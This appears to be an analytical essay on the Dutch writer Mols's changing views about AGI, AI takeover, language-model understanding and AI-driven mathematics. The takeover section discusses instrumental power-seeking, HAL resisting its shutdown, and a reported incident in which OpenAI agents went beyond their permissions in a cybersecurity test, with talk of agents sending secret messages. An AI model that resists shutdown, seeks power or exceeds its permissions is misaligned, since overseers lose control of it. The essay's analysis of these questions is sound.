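In 2024 Iris van Rooij, a professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and colleagues at several universities published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. According to Computable, a Dutch IT news site, she calls it "impossible" to create AGI with human-level cognition. She is not impressed by the argument that AGI is possible in principle, because something can be possible in principle but not feasible.

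The researchers support this with a thought experiment. They give an imaginary engineer every possible advantage, including perfect data and the most efficient machine learning methods possible, and ask whether the engineer could produce human-level cognition. They conclude that no conceivable method would work, because the task demands too much computing power. Van Rooij gives the example of an ordinary conversation, in which people effortlessly draw on whatever is relevant, which may be something they said fifteen minutes ago or heard last year or half a lifetime ago. Her co-author Olivia Guest says that anyone trying to achieve this with machine learning would run out of natural resources long before coming close.

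Readers of Computable objected in the comments that computing power grows exponentially. This doesn't answer the argument, because exponential growth also needs resources, which the researchers say would run out. A chess player made the better point that chess programs still played badly in 1981, and many players thought they always would. AlphaZero later taught itself the game and beat the strongest existing program. Chess is a narrow task with fixed rules, so the example doesn't refute van Rooij, but it is a reason to be cautious about saying that AI will never be able to do something.

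A more serious difficulty is that van Rooij's argument is about machines with human-level *cognition*, whereas Mols defines AGI by how well a machine performs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without thinking like him. A machine also doesn't have to learn half a lifetime of conversations if it can look them up, and Mols noted in 2025 that language models make fewer factual errors because they can use search engines and calculators. So even if van Rooij and her colleagues are right that nobody will reproduce the human mind by machine learning, AGI in Mols's sense could still arrive.

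Van Rooij has also put the matter more mildly, writing in *Denken is meer dan we denken* ("Thinking Is More than We Think") that it is disputed whether AGI can really exist (Van Rooij, 2025).

### Why a machine would want to take over

Mols's views on a machine takeover need separate treatment, because AGI could arrive without one and a machine need not be general to do great damage. His oldest argument comes from his 2012 talk in Delft, which survives in a summary by the organisers, TEDxDelft. According to the summary, he said that computers and robots don't get depressed or drink whisky, and will never take over the world or invent new mathematics. (AI has since invented new mathematics.) He also said that the human brain is there to keep the body alive and the species going, while computers have no urge to reproduce. TEDxDelft's *The one thing computers and robots will never be able to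 do* (2012), which announced the talk, summarises the argument as "It's the biology stupid!"

The summary doesn't connect these remarks, but the argument seems to run as follows. Evolution gave humans a drive to survive and multiply. Computers did not evolve, so they lack that drive. Only something with such a drive would try to take over the world, so computers won't.

The last step is the doubtful one. A system can seek power or resources because they help it to do something else, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody who can switch the system off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require a love of life or a wish for offspring. *Turings tango* itself gives a fictional example, HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL doesn't want children, but it is responsible for a space mission,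 and it discovers by lip-reading that the astronauts plan to shut it down.

This reply shows only that a takeover doesn't need a biological motive, not that a takeover is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone, believe that such a system develops goals of its own and comes to see humans as an obstacle. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who accepts about half of their case, objects that the book proves less than it claims and barely argues for two of the premises it needs. The book defends another premise at length, that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Mols's biological argument doesn't address that premise, because it concerns only whether an AI would want to.

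*Slim, slimmer, slimst* returns to the question of an AI takeover. When he announced the book, Mols stressed that people still design, build and maintain all AI. The science site Kennislink praised him in June 2023 for debunking breathless doom stories, and De Ingenieur recommended the book to anyone overwhelmed by negative news about AI. Mols quotes both reviews on his blog and writes for De Ingenieur, so the reviews are better evidence of the book's reassuring tone than of its quality.

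By September 2026 Mols had shifted his focus from the nature of machines to the responsibility of people. In his opinion piece about OpenAI's agents, which Baijens introduced, he complains that news reports made them sound too clever to control. He recalls that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that artificial creatures will turn on their makers. Mols finds it interesting that Asimov treated safety mainly as a design problem, to be solved by building robots that behave safely.

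VUB, a university in Brussels, describes what is probably the same incident, in which OpenAI's agents went further than they were allowed to during a large cybersecurity test. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then spoke of "AI civilisations" whose members sent secret messages and sacrificed themselves. Mols has a point about such language. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models.

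But software without any will to survive evidently went further than it should have. This slightly supports the reply to Mols's 2012 argument, though it was far from a takeover. Saying that humans make AI is also a weak reply, because people who worry about losing control already agree that safety is a design problem. They doubt that anyone has solved it, since the designers don't fully understand what they have made.

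### The verdict two years later

Forecasts of AGI have become no more modest since Mols called them nonsense. In March 2025 Fortune quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* reported in April 2026 that Amodei expected AI to outperform humans at a wide array of important tasks in as little as a year or two. His earliest date was now about a year later. Amodei also has a commercial interest, which is one of the causes of hype that Mols warns about. Van Rooij and her colleagues, by contrast, expect that human-level AGI will probably never come.

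An outsider can judge these forecasts better by the definition of AGI than by the forecasters' sincerity. In October 2025, Mols himself described language models as having become general tools that could program, reason and win a gold medal in a mathematics competition for the world's best school pupils. Very few people can do all of that. Mols could object that good performance isn't the same as general competence, and point to the large gaps he still saw in AI's abilities in the physical world. But AI that equals or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks was no longer a remote prospect, and it had been a mistake to call the claim that AGI was close nonsense.

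The verdict is more convincing against the claim that AI will soon match people at everything. In 2025 Mols listed some of the same weaknesses in AI as in 2024, such as causal reasoning and thinking in concepts, but added that they applied "for the time being".

He did not say whether this changed his mind about AGI. In the 2025 essay, he attributes the belief that human-like AI is near to optimists, and contrasts them with pessimists who see only irresponsible hype. His last known verdict on AGI dates from June 2024.

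## Whether language models understand, reason and create

In 2012, Mols wrote that Watson did not understand Jeopardy the way Ken Jennings did. He didn't define understanding, but he said that Watson and Deep Blue both lacked intuition and a feeling for the beauty of a metaphor or a chess position. A machine without that feeling could still work out what a metaphor means, which is all a quiz clue requires. Watson's victory showed that a computer could handle a good deal of figurative language.

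Mols opened his chapter on chatbots with a remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that whether a computer can think is no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. If Dijkstra is right, much of the argument about Watson is about the use of a word. But Mols kept returning to a practical question that anyone can test, which is whether a machine still gives right answers when someone changes the situation a little. A machine that doesn't understand its answers should then go wrong.

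### A judge in the Turing test

A chat is a poor test of understanding, because people are quick to see understanding where there is none. Mols writes in *Turings tango* that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew that Eliza, the chatbot he had written, was only a program, but still sent colleagues out of the room so that she could confide in it.

On 7 June 2014, Mols was one of thirty judges in a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. He describes in Communications of the ACM how he chatted with a human and a chatbot side by side in each of five five-minute sessions. One chatbot, Elbot, revealed that it was a chatbot several times. It promised to get back to him the next day about the situation in Ukraine, mentioned its "makers", and replied "I favor complete impartiality" when he asked for its favourite memory. It also produced a long answer faster than anyone could type. Mols (2014) wrote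 on his blog that he was fairly sure he had spotted four of the five chatbots.

Ten judges took another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, for a human. Eugene played a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa, which excused gaps in its knowledge and English. The organisers announced "an historic milestone" in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). AI experts disputed this, including the professor in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Mols accepted that Eugene had met Turing's thirty per cent threshold, but he called the test outdated. He objected that the threshold was arbitrary, five minutes was too short, the test rewarded tricks, and it gave a yes or no answer although intelligence comes in degrees.

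The result counted against a claim in his own 2012 book, that a machine that passes the Turing test must have a large measure of general human intelligence because a conversation can be about anything. Eugene had no such intelligence. Mols had already called the thirty per cent threshold lenient in the book, so he did not change the rules afterwards, but he had overestimated how much a short chat reveals. His method of catching chatbots is also outdated. He asked about memories, friends and opinions because chatbots of 2014 could not keep a life story consistent, but a present-day language model can invent one and keep to it.

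### Common sense from 2018 to 2024

In October 2018, Mols compared AI to a laser, which is very powerful but only in a narrow area, and human intelligence to a light bulb, which is weaker but lights up much more. He also wrote that AI systems lacked much of the common sense humans have.

He explained what he meant in *Gezond verstand* ("Common Sense"), an article for De Ingenieur about Yejin Choi, who led a large project on common sense at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Mols (2020) defined common sense as the basic practical knowledge and reasoning that people use in everyday situations. Most people know that water is wet, that food spoils if you leave the fridge open and that someone who laughs is probably happy. In one of his examples, a system read that Nikola Tesla moved to Prague in 1880 and correctly answered where he moved that year. When someone added the sentence that Thompson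 moved to Chicago in 1881, the system changed its answer to Chicago. Mols concluded that computers were extremely good at statistical patterns in language but did not remotely understand language as people do.

This is a good test, because the extra sentence wouldn't confuse a human reader. The test shows that the system had hardly processed the first sentence, even when its answer was right. But the systems tested were those of 2020, and current chatbots still answer correctly when the extra sentence is added.

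Three years later David Danks, the philosopher who doubted self-driving cars, made the same complaint. He told Mols in the May 2023 interview that deep learning was not good at planning, reasoning with symbols or settling conflicts between parties with different values. Danks had put all the assignments for his courses through ChatGPT. He found that it could summarise a topic at the level of Wikipedia but was bad at drawing conclusions and building arguments. He gave no marks or numbers, and ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time. He also admitted that ChatGPT had made him wonder how deep human conversation is, since he sometimes caught himself teaching on autopilot.

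The panel that Mols moderated in Heidelberg in September 2024 disagreed about how long such weaknesses would last. Mols begins his summary, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Paradox of Artificial Intelligence*, by repeating his view that toddlers have more common sense than AI. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought human intelligence probably evolved for looking after helpless children, which requires reading their intentions. People also know what they don't know and signal it to each other, and she said AI models struggled with this. Brigitte Röder, a neuropsychologist in Hamburg, argued that the brain has to form general rules because it is slow and has little memory.

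Eric Schulz, who directs an AI institute in Munich, replied that anyone who says AI cannot do something should add "yet". His group had asked models that can process images whether towers of blocks would fall over, and the models were almost as good as people. According to Schulz, the newest models were also getting quite good at common sense, which earlier ones had been rather bad at. He gave no scores, and predicting that a tower will fall is easier than building one. Still, this was the kind of knowledge in which Mols had just said toddlers were ahead of AI.

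A year later, Mols's list of what AI lacked looked different:

| Ability | Mols, October 2023 and June 2024 | Mols, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | Humans are better | Models have little sense of knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Learning from few examples | Humans are better (2024 only) | Not on the list |
| Generalising | Humans are better | Not on the list; he calls the models general and versatile |
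| Cause and effect, abstraction | Humans are better | Models have a limited ability |
| The physical world | Not a separate item | Models hardly understand it |
| Planning | Not on the list | Models have a limited ability |

He doesn't explain the changes. Some of them are due to the earlier lists covering AI in general and the last one covering generative AI, but the light bulb was also no longer presented as purely human.

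### When the parrot began to think

Mols published the new list on 13 October 2025, shortly before the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release, in the essay *Toen de papegaai begon te denken* ("When the Parrot Began to Think"). The title refers to the "stochastic parrot", a label that the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced in a 2021 paper. They meant that a language model strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to their meaning.

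The parrot label combines a claim about copying with a claim about meaning. Mols mainly attacks the claim about copying. He complains that people constantly bring up the parrot to argue that ChatGPT only repeats existing patterns.

Mols first argues that skills such as arithmetic emerged purely from predicting words. "Purely" is too strong, because he writes in the same essay that the models also learn from human feedback, that their training material includes mathematics and computer code, and that developers have added what he calls reasoning-like auxiliary engines. Even with that help, it is remarkable that the models learned to calculate at all.

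Mols then cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. He thinks an unreliable chatterbox or a plagiarism robot could never have done this. He is right about plagiarism, since the problems are new every year. Someone who thinks language models are parrots could answer that they recombined familiar proof techniques in a new order, but most teenagers who win medals do the same, so the argument would apply to them too.

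Mols credits the models' improvement both to the search engines and calculators they can now use and to stepwise reasoning. The models learn to spell out their thinking, a bit like a person reasoning aloud, and so make fewer mistakes. Only the stepwise reasoning is relevant to whether the model itself can think, because looking up a fact does not require understanding it. The difference hardly matters to a user who just wants a correct answer.

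Mols argues that the models' remaining errors call for care but aren't a reason to dismiss the models, and advises readers to treat them as creative sparring partners instead of fact machines. This advice works for someone looking for ideas, but less well for someone who asks about a medicine and can't judge the answer.

He also observes that the models, like people, have limited rationality, though the limits differ, and that this makes them more like people than like traditional, faultless computers. This disrupts the division of labour in the Turing Tango. In 2012 the computer's precision made up for human sloppiness, but by 2025 the human had to catch the computer's mistakes.

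Mols says in the essay's title and again near its end that the parrot has begun to think. In April 2016 he had set aside the question of how far machines can think, calling it philosophical. The essay doesn't really settle that question, because all its evidence is about what the models can do. This evidence refutes the claim that they only copy, but it neither supports nor refutes the claim about meaning.

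### Creativity with a small c

Mols changed his mind more clearly about creativity. TEDxDelft wrote in its summary of his 2012 talk that computers "are not creative". By November 2019 he thought they sometimes were. His example was the computer that beat the best human go players with moves they had at first thought were stupid.

A better example appeared in an NRC article of 25 February 2023 on whether the next Einstein will be a computer. In 2016 the physicist Mario Krenn was doing doctoral research with Anton Zeilinger, who later won a Nobel Prize. They wanted to create certain new quantum states in the laboratory but could not think of a way. Krenn suspected that human intuition was the obstacle, so he wrote a program called Melvin, trained it on simpler quantum systems and had it propose more complicated experiments. Melvin soon produced a set-up that no physicist would have thought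 of, and a few years later it worked.

Krenn told Mols that none of the physicists who wrote the resulting paper had come up with its central idea. They thanked Melvin in the paper for analysing hundreds of millions of experiments. The result was new and useful, even though Melvin's method sounds like the brute calculation that Mols had held against Deep Blue. The physicists, not Melvin, then saw what was general in the solution and turned it into a concept for a new type of entanglement, the quantum link between particles at a distance.

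In the article, Mols therefore asked the more demanding question of when AI will both make a discovery by itself and explain it clearly and patiently to human scientists.

In the October 2025 essay, Mols credits language models with creativity "with a small c", which he distinguishes from the creativity of Kafka or Einstein. He thinks the models show that creativity is much less mysterious than many people believe, and concludes that neither intelligence nor creativity is uniquely human. He doesn't say how to recognise Kafka's or Einstein's kind of creativity. Mathematics is the best place to look for it, because people can at least agree on whether a mathematical result is correct and new.

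### Inventing new mathematics

According to the 2012 summary, computers "will never invent new mathematics". The summary gives no reason, and the limits of logic that Mols describes in *Turings tango* are not enough to support the claim. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that logical systems can contain true statements that nobody can prove within the system. In 1936 Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Mols explains in the book that there will therefore always be problems that a machine following logical rules cannot solve. But such a machine may still solve many others, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians escape these limits.

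In *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, the abstract of his September 2025 talk in Heidelberg, Arora mentions two common grounds for scepticism, Gödel's theorem and the belief that AI can't get beyond the human texts from which it learned. Arora questioned both, and Mols (2025) described his approach in *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*. It uses Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof in a form that lets a computer check every step. A model can then try many proofs and learn from those that pass, much as the go computer learned by playing against itself, so it no longer depends only on what humans have written.

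Arora defined a superhuman AI mathematician as one that can prove more theorems than humans have. This is easy to measure but is a strange standard, since a computer can produce endless correct theorems that interest nobody. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis makes this objection by quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that what mattered was "not theorems, by themselves".

Arora also told the audience that people still had to rewrite proofs in Lean but that AI would do it very soon, and it now does. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that has solved long-standing open problems by itself, with a computer checking every proof.

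Other systems write their arguments in ordinary mathematical language, and their results came quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that mathematicians were using AI to discover and prove in a day what would once have taken weeks or months, though no single result was yet a world-beating breakthrough. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had mostly tried to prove Erdős right, and the counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which few specialists in this kind of geometry know well. So humans may have missed the counterexample for accidental reasons.

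That explanation is less convincing for the Jacobian conjecture, which had been unresolved for 87 years. It is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found by the company's model Claude Fable. Anyone can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place.

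The mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that the solution had been found by brute force, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge infers that finding it took some creativity. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in Nature that mathematicians were seeing glimpses of original thought in other AI solutions too, because they made surprising connections between fields.

The 2012 prediction was therefore wrong, and "a small c" already looks too modest for the mathematics of 2026. The answer to Mols's 2023 question is mixed, because AI made the discovery but Tao then worked out for other people why the counterexample was less miraculous than it looked.

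### Whether a proof shows understanding

Whether language models understand depends on what understanding means. If it means using an idea correctly in a new situation, these proofs are strong evidence that they do. The system that answered that Tesla had moved to Chicago relied on a shallow trick that one extra sentence could break, and a trick of that kind does not lead to a counterexample that mathematicians had missed for decades.

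Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says in Fortune (2026) that understanding lies in knowing what to ask. By that stricter standard the evidence is weaker. Humans had posed both the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture, and Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. Celeste Kidd made a similar point in Heidelberg, saying that people don't just play chess and go but also invented them. If understanding requires a feeling for beauty, as Mols suggested in 2012, no theorem can show that a model understands.

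Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Danks told Mols that deep learning succeeds where people can measure what matters and define success, and in mathematics a proof checker does both. Danks was too pessimistic about reasoning, but his criterion helps to explain why AI advanced so fast in mathematics. It is also a reason not to expect the same speed in fields where nobody can say exactly what a good answer is.

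### The limits Mols still saw in 2025

Of the limits Mols listed in October 2025, the limited ability to reason has held up least well. Nine months later, it no longer described what the best models could do in mathematics. The same is true of abstract thinking, at least in a field where the abstractions are precise.

His claim about the physical world is more defensible. Kidd pointed out that a child who encounters an apple sees and feels it, whereas a computer gets a labelled picture. In April 2025 Mols interviewed Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She described AI as impressive at reasoning but confined to the digital world, and robots as having bodies but little intelligence. Waymo's driverless taxis show that AI can act in the physical world within a well-mapped city, but they are weak evidence about language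 models, and driving requires no sense of touch.

Rus also gave Mols an example of poor causal reasoning. When her group examined the neural network steering its self-driving car, they found that it attended to the whole image, including the bushes and trees beside the road, whereas human drivers look mostly at the horizon and the edges of the road. Rus was developing "liquid networks", which can learn to connect causes with effects. If they work well outside the laboratory, the weakness is limited to one type of network and does not apply to AI in general.

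The remaining items are too vague to check. Mols names no task, so "limited" planning could mean failing to organise a dinner or failing to run a company. The unwritten knowledge that models lack keeps changing because, as he writes, they now also learn from video and audio. His statement that they have no internal model of how the world works is about what happens inside the network. A model that correctly predicts whether a tower of blocks will fall may have learned something about gravity or only what unstable towers look like. To find out, a researcher would have to change the blocks, the angle and the light, as Mols recommends for robots, and preferably also look inside the network.
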